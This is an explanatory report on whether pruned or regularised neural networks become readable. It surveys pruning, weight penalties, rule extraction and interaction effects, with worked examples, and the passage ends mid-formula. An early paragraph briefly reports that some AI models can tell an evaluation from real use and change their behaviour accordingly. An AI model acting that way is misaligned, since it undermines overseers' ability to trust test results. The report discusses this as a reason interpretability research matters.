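# Whether pruned or regularised neural networks become human-interpretable

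## How networks are simplified, and what it means to read one

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the weights by adjusting them a little at a time until the program's outputs fit a collection of examples. The finished network may recognise handwriting or write code very well while its makers cannot say how, because even a small network has thousands of weights and a large one has billions.

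Since the late 1980s, researchers have found ways to remove a large share of those weights from a trained network, or to penalise large or numerous weights during training, often with little loss of accuracy. People might be able to read the smaller network that results by following the surviving connections and working out what function they compute. *Less is More* (Merkle, Weber and colleagues, 2023) started from the plausible hypothesis that a network with fewer weights would be easier to explain to people.

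The answer matters because people now check networks mostly by running them on fresh examples and counting the errors, which can miss problems that reading would catch. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) describes a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. Asthmatic patients in the data did die less often, because they got more aggressive treatment, so a test on further patients from the same records would not have revealed a problem. But a hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have given asthmatic patients less care, and anyone who had read the rule "asthma lowers the risk" could have predicted this.

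Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability*, cite experiments from the 2010s in which image classifiers labelled pictures that looked like white noise as particular objects, with 99.99% confidence. A newer problem for testing is that some models can now distinguish an evaluation from real use and change their behaviour to match, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release for an international expert review. Reading a network would not make it more reliable, as Zhang and colleagues point out, but it would make failures easier to find and trace to a cause. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) makes roughly this case for training networks with very few connections, a project the company calls "a very ambitious bet".

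### A network with six weights

A network consists of units. Each unit multiplies every one of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a nonlinear function. A common choice is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which turns a negative sum into zero and leaves a positive one alone. Here is a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, two units in the middle and one output, y:

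h₁ = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, 0.1x₁ + 0.2x₂)

y = h₁ + 0.1h₂

The two middle units form one layer, and the output forms another. Most units also add a constant, called the bias, which this example omits. The output here also skips the ReLU. If x₁ is 3 and x₂ is 1, then h₁ is 5, h₂ is 0.5 and y is 5.05.

Training starts from random weights. A formula called the loss measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers, for instance by averaging the squared differences over all the examples. The training procedure then calculates whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the loss, and moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this thousands of times.

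If we now set the three smallest weights to zero (the 0.1 and 0.2 that feed the second unit, and the 0.1 that leads out of it), the output for the same inputs changes from 5.05 to 5. The second unit no longer has any connections, so it can be removed, leaving y = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂). Anyone can read this as twice the first input minus the second, or zero if that would be negative.

This example shows what pruning is hoped to achieve, but real networks are much larger. LeNet-300-100, a small classifier of handwritten digits often used in pruning research, takes in 784 pixel values and passes them through layers of 300, 100 and 10 units. It has about 266,000 weights. In *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks* (2015), Han, Tran and colleagues removed 92% of them without increasing the error rate, which went from 1.64% to 1.59%. The remaining 22,000 weights are still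 too many for a person to read the way one can read three. Even a few weights can be hard to interpret, because they can combine inputs in ways that no sum of separate effects reproduces.

### Pruning

Nearly all pruning methods follow the same loop. Blalock, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues (2020), in *What is the State of Neural Network Pruning?*, who went through 81 papers on the subject, set it out as follows:

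1. Train the network until it stops improving.
2. Give each weight a score that estimates how much it matters.
3. Set the lowest-scoring weights to zero and hold them there.
4. Train the remaining weights further, to recover the lost accuracy.
5. Go back to step 2, as often as desired.

Pruning turns a network f(x; W) into f(x; M ⊙ W′), where M is a mask of zeros and ones that multiplies the weights one by one. W′ differs from W because retraining changes the surviving weights, so anyone reading the pruned network sees new values rather than a subset of the original weights.

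The simplest score is the size of the weight, ignoring its sign. A weight near zero passes on little of the signal, so removing it should do little harm. Janowsky proposed this score in 1989, and Han and colleagues revived it in 2015, setting each layer's cut-off in proportion to the spread of that layer's weights. They reduced AlexNet, an image classifier, from 61 million weights to 6.7 million with no loss of accuracy. Retraining let them cut the connections to about a tenth of the original number before accuracy began to fall, compared with about a third without retraining.

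A weight's size is a crude guide to its importance, because a small weight on a strong signal can matter more than a large weight on a weak one. Pruning methods for large language models therefore tend to use more than size. *ROSE* (2026) describes Wanda as scoring each weight by its size and the activity of the unit that feeds it. SparseGPT uses the curvature of each layer's error to adjust the remaining weights so that they compensate for the removed ones.

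Pruning can happen in one cut (one-shot) or over many rounds (iterative). Han and colleagues could shrink AlexNet only fivefold in a single cut, but ninefold over several rounds. More recent work suggests that iterative pruning isn't always better. In *One Shot vs. Iterative*, Janusz, Wojnar and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods using the same scoring rule and final sparsity, and found one-shot better when pruning was mild and iterative better when it was severe. *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely* (2026) puts the crossover at around 80% of weights removed, for a fixed retraining budget. Making a network small enough to read means removing well over 80% of its weights, so iterative pruning is the natural choice. But each round requires retraining, which becomes a serious obstacle for networks with billions of weights.

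Pruning methods also differ in what they remove. Unstructured pruning removes single weights regardless of their position, while structured pruning removes whole units, or whole filters in an image network. *SparseDecoding* (2026) explains that scattered zeros leave irregular patterns that chips handle badly, whereas removing whole units leaves a smaller, ordinary network. A compromise keeps a fixed number of weights in every small group, such as two in every four. For a human reader, removing units leaves fewer things to name, but each surviving unit may still have hundreds of inputs. Removing single weights can leave a unit with only a handful of inputs, which is much closer to the toy network above.

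Almost none of this work was meant to make networks easier for people to understand. The usual goals were to reduce storage, computation and energy use, and nearly all the papers that Blalock and colleagues surveyed judged quality by accuracy at classifying images. Han and colleagues plotted the surviving weights in LeNet's first layer and noted in passing that most of them led from the middle of the image, where the digits are. Pruning had therefore shown which pixels the network used, but not what it did with them.

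### Rewinding, and the lottery ticket

In a variant of pruning described in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle and Carbin (2018) trained a network, pruned its smallest weights and reset each remaining weight to its random value from before training. They then trained the pruned network and repeated the cycle, removing about 20% of the remaining weights each time. Three rounds leave about half of the original weights, seven leave 21% and fifteen leave under 4%.

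On LeNet, the version with 21% of its weights reached its lowest validation loss 38% sooner than the full network. Accuracy on new images was about 0.3 percentage points higher than the full network's when 13.5% of the weights remained, and equal to it when 3.6% remained. Frankle and Carbin called such a subnetwork a winning ticket because, among the many subnetworks in the original, it happened to have starting values from which training goes well. As a control, they kept the same connections but drew new random starting values. These networks learned more slowly and lost accuracy after little pruning.

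For larger networks, researchers got better results by rewinding the weights to a point slightly after the start of training rather than to their initial values, a procedure that *Considering Layerwise Importance in the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2023) calls lottery ticket rewinding. Maene, Li and Moens (2021), in *Towards Understanding Iterative Magnitude Pruning*, showed that a more stable training method makes a full reset work for large networks too. They also argued that winning tickets retrain to the same region of solutions that the dense network had already found, so no one could have found the ticket without training the dense network first.

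In the control experiment, the same connections with different weights produced a worse network. A reader therefore needs the weights, as well as a diagram of the surviving connections, to know what function a network computes.

### Penalties on weights

Regularisation simplifies a network during training, instead of cutting weights afterwards. It adds a penalty on the weights to the loss, so the network has to balance accuracy against simplicity. Three penalties are common, and they have quite different effects, which are easiest to see on a single weight.

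Suppose the loss for a weight w is (w − a)²/2, so its best value without a penalty is a, and suppose each penalty has strength 0.5.

The L2 penalty, also known as weight decay, adds 0.5·w²/2 to the loss. The slope of the total loss is then (w − a) + 0.5w, where a is the weight's best value without the penalty. This slope is zero at w = a/1.5, so every nonzero weight shrinks by a third but stays nonzero.

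The L1 penalty adds 0.5·|w| to the loss. This term pulls the weight towards zero with a force of 0.5, however small the weight gets. If a, the weight's value without the penalty, lies within 0.5 of zero, the weight becomes exactly zero. Otherwise it ends up 0.5 closer to zero than a.

The L0 penalty adds 0.5 to the loss for each nonzero weight, whatever its size. Suppose the loss without the penalty is (w − a)²/2. Shrinking w only part of the way from a to zero raises this loss without reducing the penalty, so the best choice is either to keep w at a, for a total of 0.5, or to set it to zero, for a total of a²/2. When a = 0.3, setting w to zero gives 0.045, so zero is better. When a = 2, it gives 2, so w stays at a. The two options are equal at a = 1.

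| Best value without a penalty | With L2 | With L1 | With L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.53 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.5 | 2 |

(In a real network the best value of one weight depends on all the others, so the sums are not this clean.)

L0 seems well suited to making a network readable because it removes connections without distorting the rest, but training cannot use it directly. The penalty is the same for every nonzero weight, so small changes in a weight don't show whether to remove it, and trying every combination of n weights would take 2ⁿ trials. Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization*, got around this by multiplying each weight by a gate, a random number between 0 and 1 drawn from a distribution that gives exactly 0 and exactly 1 a real chance of coming up. The penalty then applies to the expected number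 of open (nonzero) gates, which changes smoothly as training adjusts the distribution, so training can proceed in small steps as usual. If all the weights of a unit share one gate, the same method removes whole units.

Some engineers now use L0 penalties to make networks easier for people to interpret. *Interval and fuzzy physics-augmented neural networks (iPANN and fPANN) for uncertainty quantification* (2026) uses L0 gates in networks that predict how a material responds to load, on the ground that too many active weights make the learned response harder to interpret even when the predictions are accurate. For compression, Han and colleagues found that L1 gave better accuracy immediately after pruning, because it had pushed more weights close to zero, but that L2 gave better accuracy after retraining.

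### Four meanings of "interpretable"

Calling a pruned network interpretable can mean at least four different things. Lipton complained in 2016 that papers used the word as if everyone agreed on its meaning, when it covered several different ideas, and asked that anyone claiming interpretability define it first. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still describes the concept as ill-defined.

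In the strictest sense, a network is readable if a person can simulate it by taking the inputs and weights and working through every step to the output in reasonable time. The pruned toy network easily meets this standard. Size determines whether a model meets it, and Lipton notes that a compact neural network could be easier to simulate than a very deep decision tree, despite decision trees' reputation for being interpretable. There is no standard way to measure how easily a person can simulate a model. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) counted correct answers to multiple-choice survey questions about a formula's output.

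Zhang and colleagues think this standard is too strict. By their definition, the source code of the Linux operating system is interpretable because explanations of it are available in terms that people understand, even though no one could run it in their head. The disagreement matters for pruning because a large network might qualify if understandable parts are enough, but only a tiny one ever will if a person must be able to simulate it.

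On the second meaning, each part has a role that a person can name. A node in a decision tree, for example, might stand for "patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". Units in ordinary networks seldom have a single role like this. According to OpenAI, most of them seem to perform many distinct functions, and one suspected cause is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units. Names can also mislead. In Lipton's example, a linear model may give flu vaccination a positive or a negative weight depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity, so "the effect of vaccination" would be a poor name for that weight.

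A third use of the word requires only that the explanation of a single output look sensible. The usual tool for image classifiers is the saliency map, a picture that marks the parts of the input that most affected the output according to some formula. One common formula measures how much the output would change if each input changed slightly. For the pruned toy network at x₁ = 3, x₂ = 1, this gives 2 for the first input and −1 for the second. At x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3, the ReLU outputs zero, so both values are zero and the map is blank. The first map is informative, but neither reveals the network's rule. Lipton makes the same complaint about real saliency maps, which can change a great deal when a single pixel does, and adds that explanations tuned to please people may be plausible but wrong.

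Finally, "interpretable" can mean that a short description predicts what the network will do on inputs that weren't used to write the description. For example, in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) studied how a small language model trained on Python code decides whether to close one bracket or two. They concluded that it averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. This implies that a long list should dilute the average and make the model answer wrongly, which is what happened. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) apply the same standard to single weights. A language model describes when a given weight matters, and the description gets credit only if it is accurate on new text.

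In this report, a function is readable if a person can state it, follow it and use it to predict outputs on new inputs. For checking a network, this definition has an advantage over a sensible-looking picture because failed predictions expose a wrong description.

Researchers have used four broad families of test:

- In human tasks, people predict a model's output or answer questions about it, and experimenters count how often they are right.
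- In the labelling of units, a person or another model names whatever makes a unit respond.
- With saliency maps, people or a formula judge whether the marked regions are the ones that ought to matter.
- With circuits and ablation, researchers pick out the units and connections that they think carry out a behaviour, replace the others with zero or their average value, and see whether the behaviour survives.

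## From weight decay to if-then rules, 1986 to 2000

Weight decay, the L2 penalty, was used early on partly to make networks easier to interpret. Hinton (1986), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, trained a network on two family trees with the same structure, one English and one Italian, each with twelve people. Given a person and a relationship, such as Colin and "has aunt", the network had to identify everyone who fitted, in this case Colin's two aunts. Hinton trained it on 100 of the trees' 104 such facts and tested it on the other four. It got all four right in one run and three right in another that started from different random weights.

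Each of the 24 people had a separate input unit, so nothing in the input indicated who was related to whom. These inputs fed six hidden units (units between the input and the output). Each weight into a hidden unit therefore corresponded to one person, and Hinton could see what the unit responded to by drawing its 24 weights and looking for the large ones. One unit separated the English from the Italians. Another tracked a person's generation, and a third the branch of the family, although the training facts never mentioned either. None of the six tracked a person's sex, probably because the relationship already determines the sex of the person in the answer, as an aunt is always a woman.

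Hinton said he added weight decay "to make it easier to interpret the weights". After every update, he shrank all the weights by 0.2%. Weights that did nothing to reduce the error shrank towards zero, while a useful weight settled where training increased its size as fast as decay reduced it. Its final size therefore showed how much it helped to reduce the error.

Weight decay also sometimes produced two units with nearly the same weights, each performing half of one function, which gave a reader more units to examine. This happened because decay penalises the square of each weight, so one weight of 1 incurs a penalty of 1, while two weights of 0.5 incur a total of only 0.5.

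Hinton could say what several of the units that encoded people represented, but he gave no such description of the twelve central units, which combined the person with the relationship. Some parts of the network had a clear role, but nobody could state the whole function. Hinton remarked that scientists would not normally be satisfied with a theory made of very many statistical "laws" that took a lot of computation to apply.

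Researchers designed the best-known pruning methods of the next few years mainly to make networks faster and better on new examples, rather than easier to interpret. Yann LeCun and colleagues used the curvature of the loss to estimate how much the error would rise if they removed a given weight. Babak Hassibi and David Stork refined this by also correcting the remaining weights after each removal, and they mentioned rule extraction as a possible benefit.

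### From a pruned network to four rules

Rudy Setiono and Huan Liu, at the National University of Singapore, pruned networks in order to read them. Setiono and Liu (1995), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Rule Extraction*, argued that people saw networks as black boxes only because nobody had a proper technique for extracting rules. Lu, Setiono and Liu (1995), in *NeuroRule*, worked through such a technique on invented records of people, each with nine attributes such as salary, commission, age and make of car. In one task, a person belonged to Group A in any of these cases, and otherwise to Group B:

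- under 40, with a salary of 50,000 to 100,000
- 40 to 59, with a salary of 75,000 to 125,000
- 60 or over, with a salary of 25,000 to 75,000

Lu and colleagues trained the network on 1,000 records and their groups, without giving it the definition. They turned the attributes into 86 yes/no inputs, such as whether the salary was at least 100,000. The network had four hidden units, each of which could output any value between −1 and 1.

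The penalty used in training had two parts. One was ordinary weight decay, which kept large weights from growing too far. The other added βw²/(1 + βw²) for each weight w, where β is a constant. With β = 1, this is about 0.01 for a weight of 0.1, 0.96 for 5 and 0.99 for 10. The second part therefore pulls small weights towards zero, as an L2 penalty does, but is nearly the same for all large weights, as an L0 penalty is.

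Lu and colleagues pruned their network in rounds. They scored each input connection by multiplying the weight into the hidden unit by the weight out of it, removed the connections with the lowest scores, and retrained, repeating this as long as accuracy stayed above 90%. By their count, 17 of 386 connections remained, along with seven inputs and three hidden units.

They still found this network "very difficult to articulate". A unit with seven yes/no inputs can receive 128 input patterns, and its output varies continuously.

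To get around this, they ran all the training records through the network, grouped similar outputs of each hidden unit, and replaced every output with the average of its group. They then checked that accuracy held. If it had fallen, they would have made the groups narrower. The first unit ended up with the values −1, 0 and 1, the second with 0 and 1, and the third with −1, 0.24 and 1, which leaves 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 combinations.

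**Writing the rules.** Five of the 18 combinations lead to Group A. Three of the five fit a single rule: the second unit is 0 and the third is −1, whatever the first one does. It remains to trace these values back to the inputs. The second unit has only two inputs left, and it is 0 when the salary is under 100,000 and the age is under 40. The third is −1 when the person earns no commission. (It is also −1 for people of 60 or over with a salary of at least 25,000, but nobody can be both over 60 and under 40.) Putting these together gives the first of the final rules, and the other two combinations give the rest:

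1. Salary under 100,000, no commission, age under 40: Group A.
2. Salary at least 25,000, some commission, age 60 or over: Group A.
3. Salary under 125,000, no commission, age 40 to 59: Group A.
4. Salary from 50,000 to 100,000, age under 40: Group A.
5. Everyone else: Group B.

These rules pick out exactly the same people as the original definition, even though the definition never mentions commission. In the invented data, people earned commission only if their salary was below 75,000, so "no commission" means "salary of at least 75,000".

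Someone who reads the rules can also immediately spot an error that the network's 100% accuracy on test records could not reveal. Rule 1 would put a 30-year-old with a salary of 30,000 and no commission in Group A, but the original definition puts that person in Group B. The data contained nobody like this, so more test records from the same source would never have exposed the error, just as in the pneumonia example.

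### How the rules compared with decision trees

Lu and colleagues compared their results with C4.5, a standard program that learns decision trees from data and can turn them into rules. For the task above, C4.5 produced 18 rules, eight of them for Group A, and scored 96% on the test records. In a harder task that also involved education, the network yielded five rules for Group A and C4.5 yielded ten. One of C4.5's rules depended on the make of a person's car, which had nothing to do with the answer. But only two of the network's five rules were exactly right, and the weakest was correct for about 78% of the people it covered in the larger tests.

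Lu and colleagues wrote in their introduction that the extracted rules usually have a lower error rate than those from decision trees, but their accuracy figures do not support this. Over eight tasks, the pruned networks beat C4.5 on three, tied on one and lost on four, by up to 2.2 percentage points. Lu and colleagues attributed the networks' accuracy mainly to the 90% threshold, because they pruned until accuracy was close to it. A higher threshold would have kept more connections and might have made the rules more complex. The tasks also suited the method, because every definition the networks had to learn was already a set of if-then rules.

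Breast cancer diagnosis was a fairer test, since nobody knew in advance that short rules would work. Setiono pruned networks that classified tumours as benign or malignant, and the rules he extracted were right more than 95% of the time on both the training and the test data. *Rule Extraction using Artificial Neural Networks* (Kamruzzaman and Hasan, 2005), which summarises this work, describes a widely used data set of 699 tumours with nine measurements each. In that data set 65.5% of the tumours were benign, so always answering "benign" would have been right that often.

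Alexander and Mozer, in *Template-Based Algorithms for Connectionist Rule Extraction*, got similar accuracy on breast cancer data with rules that count conditions. In a typical result, the rules classify a tumour as malignant if it meets at least four of eight conditions, such as a thickness score above 3, and at least three of a second list of six. These rules were right on 95.2% of new cases, compared with 95.8% for the networks they came from. A person could apply them by hand, so they come close to simulatability, although the paper did not test them on people.

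### Splitting a unit that has too many inputs

Tracing a hidden unit's values back to the inputs is easy when the unit has two inputs, but with 20 yes/no inputs there are over a million patterns to consider. Setiono (1997), in *Extracting Rules from Neural Networks by Pruning and Hidden-Unit Splitting*, dealt with such units by building another network. If a unit's outputs fell into three groups, for example, he treated the groups as classes and trained a small network, with its own hidden layer, to predict the class from the unit's inputs. He then pruned this network and extracted rules from it in the usual way. If one of its hidden units still had too many inputs, he split that one too.

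Setiono reported reasonably compact and accurate rules for problems in molecular biology and signal processing. Lu and colleagues had needed splitting for a genetics problem with 60 attributes, but not for most of their other problems.

Each split adds another round of substitution, which multiplies the number of combinations. Even in the salary example, one intermediate rule contained three hidden values that could each arise in two ways, giving eight combinations, six of which were contradictory or redundant. Splitting also makes the rules a less direct description of the original network, because they describe a new network trained to imitate one of its units.

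### Three straight lines for every curve

All these networks sorted things into classes. *Opening the Neural Network Black Box* (Setiono, Leow and Thong, 2000) extracts rules from networks that predict a number, such as a price, where grouping a unit's outputs into a few values would lose too much information. Its method, REFANN, replaces the smooth S-shaped curve of each hidden unit with three straight lines, a steep one in the middle and a shallower one at each end. As long as every unit stays on one of its lines, the network is a single linear equation. Each rule gives a region of the input space and the equation that applies there.

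One hidden unit gives up to three regions, and H units give up to 3^H. Four units allow 81 regions, and the eight with which Setiono and colleagues started each network would allow 6,561, so the maximum number of regions depends heavily on how many units the pruning removes.

In their first example, they predicted the performance of 209 computers from six technical attributes. Pruning left one hidden unit and four attributes, and the data reached only two of the unit's three lines. To use the result, a person first works out

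S = 3.00 × minimum memory + 2.69 × maximum memory + 258.10 × cache + 281.53 × maximum channels.

If S is below about 111,189, the predicted performance is

4.96 + 0.0036 × minimum memory + 0.0032 × maximum memory + 0.309 × cache + 0.337 × maximum channels.

Otherwise the constant is −453 and every other coefficient is about 4.4 times as large. A computer with a minimum memory of 2,000, a maximum of 8,000, a cache of 32 and 16 channels has an S of about 40,000, so its predicted performance is about 53. Anyone with a calculator can work this out, and can see that the same four attributes matter throughout but that improving them raises predicted performance much more in large machines. On 21 test computers, the rules' average error was 13.0, compared with 11.5 for the pruned network and 35.4 for ordinary linear regression.

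Setiono and colleagues chose this example partly because so few hidden units survived. When they repeated the experiment on ten different splits of the data, the pruned networks kept two hidden units on average and the rules' average error was 30.0. Other data sets needed many more equations:

| What the network predicted | Examples | Hidden units left (average) | Linear equations (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
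| Time until breast cancer recurs | 194 | 1.0 | 2.3 |
| Computer performance | 209 | 2.0 | 5.1 |
| Fuel consumption of cars | 392 | 3.3 | 10.7 |
| Insurance losses on cars | 164 | 3.9 | 28.9 |
| House values in Boston suburbs | 506 | 6.8 | 67.5 |

Describing the networks for Boston houses took roughly one equation for every seven or eight examples. A person could follow any one of these equations but would struggle to summarise all 67. Setiono and colleagues warned that many rules covering a few examples each don't give users meaningful knowledge. The linear equations also fitted badly where the relationship between inputs and output was highly nonlinear, and in those cases Setiono and colleagues recommended using the network itself for predictions.

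The regions can also be hard to describe, because their boundaries depend on weighted sums of several inputs. Setiono and colleagues could use C4.5 to restate a boundary as if-then rules whose conditions each test a single attribute. In their example on the fuel consumption of cars, one inequality with seven inputs became eight rules and a default.

### Ignoring the inside of the network

In *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, Thrun objected to translating a network into rules unit by unit. He argued that this works well only if the units have few connections and outputs close to on or off, and that ordinary training doesn't produce such networks. A typical hidden unit takes part in many computations and doesn't correspond to any clear logical condition. Researchers could build networks specially for rule extraction, but this would exclude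 most of the networks in use and might sacrifice the distributed representations that they often credited for good performance on new data.

Setiono and Liu's method fits this description, since it uses a penalty and pruning to make connections sparse and grouping to make the outputs discrete. Alexander and Mozer's work shows why both conditions help. A unit with ten inputs could compute any of 393,660 rules of the form "at least n of these m conditions", and one with 20 inputs could compute over 46 billion. Their shortcut needs only 30 and 110 comparisons respectively, but it assumes that units are nearly on or off. On a task of recognising promoters (stretches of DNA where the reading of a gene begins), their networks classified 94.2% of new cases correctly, while the extracted rules classified only 87.6% correctly.

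Thrun instead proposed rules about a network's inputs and outputs, then tried to prove them. He trained a network to model a robot arm with five joints and wanted rules for which positions were safe, meaning the arm would not hit the table. One candidate was that the arm is safe whenever the second joint is at 90.5° or less and the third at 27.3° or less. To check it, Thrun assumed that the joints were within these limits but the network's output was "unsafe". He gave each unit an interval of possible outputs and used the weights to narrow the intervals, working forwards and backwards through the layers. If this showed that the assumptions contradicted each other, no such input existed and the rule held for every position within the limits. He found candidates by starting from a single position and widening its limits as long as he could still prove the rule.

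The rule about the second and third joints covered 17.1% of all possible positions, but few rules were that general. The first ten rules covered 30.2% of the space on average, the first 100 covered 47.8%, and 10,000 covered only 84.4%. The remaining positions lay near the curved boundary between safe and unsafe, where no finite set of such rules can cover every position. Thrun wrote that "neural networks are their own best description" and doubted that anyone would find a way to turn arbitrary networks into compact and accurate rules.

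Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, gave up exactness to get something shorter. Their program, TREPAN, treats the network as a black box that can label any number of examples. It grows a decision tree to imitate those labels, and can invent new examples wherever it needs more evidence. It considered at least 1,000 examples before choosing each test in the tree, whereas an ordinary tree program soon runs short of data in the lower branches. Craven and Shavlik limited the trees to 15 tests and measured both how often they were right and how often they agreed with the network:

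| Task | Network's accuracy | TREPAN's accuracy | C4.5's accuracy | TREPAN's agreement with network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 71.0% | 94.1% |
| Promoters in DNA | 90.6% | 87.6% | 84.4% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 91.4% | 90.3% | 92.4% |
| Party of US politicians, from votes | 92.2% | 90.8% | 89.2% | 95.9% |

For protein-coding DNA, TREPAN's trees had ten tests on average, compared with 155 for C4.5's. Craven and Shavlik treated small trees as comprehensible because they had no good way to measure comprehension directly.

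TREPAN gives people a readable approximation of a network without pruning or otherwise simplifying the network. But the approximation can mislead them about what the network does. On the promoter data, the tree classified about one sequence in seven differently from the network, and it doesn't show which ones.

### Why the method stayed small

The rules of the 1990s came from networks with a few dozen hidden units at most, usually in a single layer. In larger networks, the number of possible input patterns and combinations of unit outputs grows quickly. Han and colleagues pruned the digit classifier LeNet-300-100 by 92% in 2015. If every unit in its first layer lost the same share of its connections, each would keep about 60 of its 784 inputs. Even if pixels were only black or white, 60 of them would have more than 10¹⁸ possible patterns. If each of the layer's 300 units had only three output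 values, there would be about 10¹⁴³ combinations. The training images would produce only a tiny fraction of these, but a rule might then cover just a handful of images, as with the Boston houses.

Extra layers make this harder, because each layer's rules have to build on those of the layer before. Thrun warned that small errors could accumulate across layers when the rules are approximate. Rules are also harder to understand when their inputs mean little on their own. A reader can make sense of "age" and "salary", but a rule about the brightness of 60 separate pixels would be hard to understand even if it were exactly right.

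Research on rule extraction continued, mostly on small tables with named columns. Kamruzzaman and Hasan's test problems in 2005 included the breast cancer data, a 14-example set about when to play golf and an 11-example set about the seasons. Some later researchers instead trained networks so that a small decision tree could imitate them. Gao and colleagues returned to very sparse networks in 2025 with language models, but they traced circuits through the surviving connections rather than trying to convert the whole network into rules.

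## Why few weights can still make an unreadable function

Rule extraction ran into trouble when a unit's output depended on many inputs at once. But even a tiny network can have inputs that only make sense together. This one has two inputs, two hidden units, six weights and one bias:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

y = h₁ − 2h₂

If the inputs are always 0 or 1, the output is 1 when exactly one input is 1. This function is called exclusive-or.

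| x₁ | x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Pruning can't make this network any smaller. When x₂ changes from 0 to 1, the output must rise if x₁ is 0 and fall if x₁ is 1. A single ReLU unit can't do both, because it always responds to an input in the same direction. Each input must therefore connect to at least two units, which takes four weights, and connecting those units to the output takes two more.

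People can read this function as "exactly one of the two", but they can't read it one input at a time. Functions like this can also get much harder to describe as the number of inputs grows. If ten 0/1 inputs have effects that add up, eleven numbers describe the whole function, one for each input plus a constant. If all ten can interact, describing the function may take a table with 1,024 rows.

### Separate and joint effects

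Functional ANOVA (analysis of variance) splits a function into the effects that inputs have separately and the effects they have together. For two inputs, the split is

f(x₁, x₂) = f₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + f₁₂(x₁, x₂).

Here f₀ is the average output. The term f₁ is the output averaged over x₂ with x₁ held fixed, minus f₀, and f₂ is the same with the two inputs swapped. The joint effect f₁₂ is what remains of the output after subtracting f₀, f₁ and f₂.

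Suppose the four possible inputs to the exclusive-or network are equally likely, so the average output is 0.5. When x₁ is 0, the output is 0 or 1 depending on x₂, so it still averages 0.5, and the same is true when x₁ is 1. So f₁ is zero everywhere, and by symmetry so is f₂. The joint effect is +0.5 when the inputs differ and −0.5 when they match, and accounts for all of the output's variance. Anyone who plotted the average output against each input would get two flat lines and might conclude that neither input matters.

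Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, define a pure interaction as the variance that no smaller group of inputs can explain. By this definition, the function "both inputs are 1" is only partly an interaction, because x₁, x₂ and the pair each account for a third of its variance. *Understanding functions by sampling, part I* (2012) describes a single-number measure of this, the mean dimension, which is the average number of inputs per effect, weighted by each effect's share of the variance. The mean dimension is 1 for a function that is a sum of single-input effects, 1.33 for "both inputs are 1" and 2 for exclusive-or.

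These shares depend on the data as well as the network. Suppose x₁ is still 1 half the time, but x₂ is 1 in 90% of cases, independently of x₁. The exclusive-or network's output then averages 0.9 when x₁ is 0 and 0.1 when x₁ is 1, so x₁ alone accounts for 64% of the variance. If both inputs can instead take any value between 0 and 1 with equal probability, 80% of the variance is joint.

### Which connections pruning has to cut

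*Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights* (Tsang, Cheng and Liu, 2017) defines a group of inputs as interacting if the function cannot be written as a sum of functions that each leave out at least one of those inputs. This definition doesn't depend on how variance is shared out.

In a network with one hidden layer, pruning can remove the interaction between two inputs, x₁ and x₂, by leaving no hidden unit connected to both. Each hidden unit then ignores at least one of the two inputs. Because the output is a weighted sum of the hidden units, it can be written as the sum of one function that doesn't depend on x₁ and another that doesn't depend on x₂, so the effects of the two inputs are additive.

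In a deeper network, two inputs can meet after the first layer. For example, x₁ might feed one unit in the first layer and x₂ another, and both units might feed the same unit in the second layer. Tsang and colleagues proved that whenever inputs interact, paths from all of them lead to at least one common hidden unit. To guarantee that an interaction is removed, pruning therefore has to eliminate every such meeting point, in every layer.

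Ordinary pruning is unlikely to stop inputs from interacting. Han and colleagues' pruned digit classifier kept only 8% of its weights, so each first-layer unit would keep about 60 of the 784 pixels, and each second-layer unit would keep 24 of its 300 inputs. If the surviving connections were random, those 24 first-layer units would together receive about 680 pixels, and almost any two pixels could still interact.

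Two inputs that share a unit don't necessarily interact, because later layers can cancel the interaction. For instance, max(0, x₁ + x₂) − max(0, −x₁ − x₂) always equals x₁ + x₂. Tsang and colleagues consider such exact cancellation very unlikely in practice.

Whether inputs interact also depends on the scale of the output. Lengerich and colleagues point out that the product x₁x₂ contains an interaction but its logarithm, log x₁ + log x₂, doesn't. Many classifiers pass their final sum through an S-shaped curve to turn it into a probability, so effects that are additive in the sum are no longer additive in the probability.

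### Counting linear pieces

Another measure of a network's complexity is the number of regions of input space in which it is a single linear equation, like those REFANN produced. Each ReLU unit switches on at a boundary where its weighted sum is zero.

With two inputs, each boundary is a straight line. The first line divides the plane into two regions, the second can add two more, the third three more, and so on. Ten units therefore give at most 1 + 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 56 regions. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2014) gives the general formula, which follows from a theorem by Zaslavsky. For n units and d inputs, the maximum is

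C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d),

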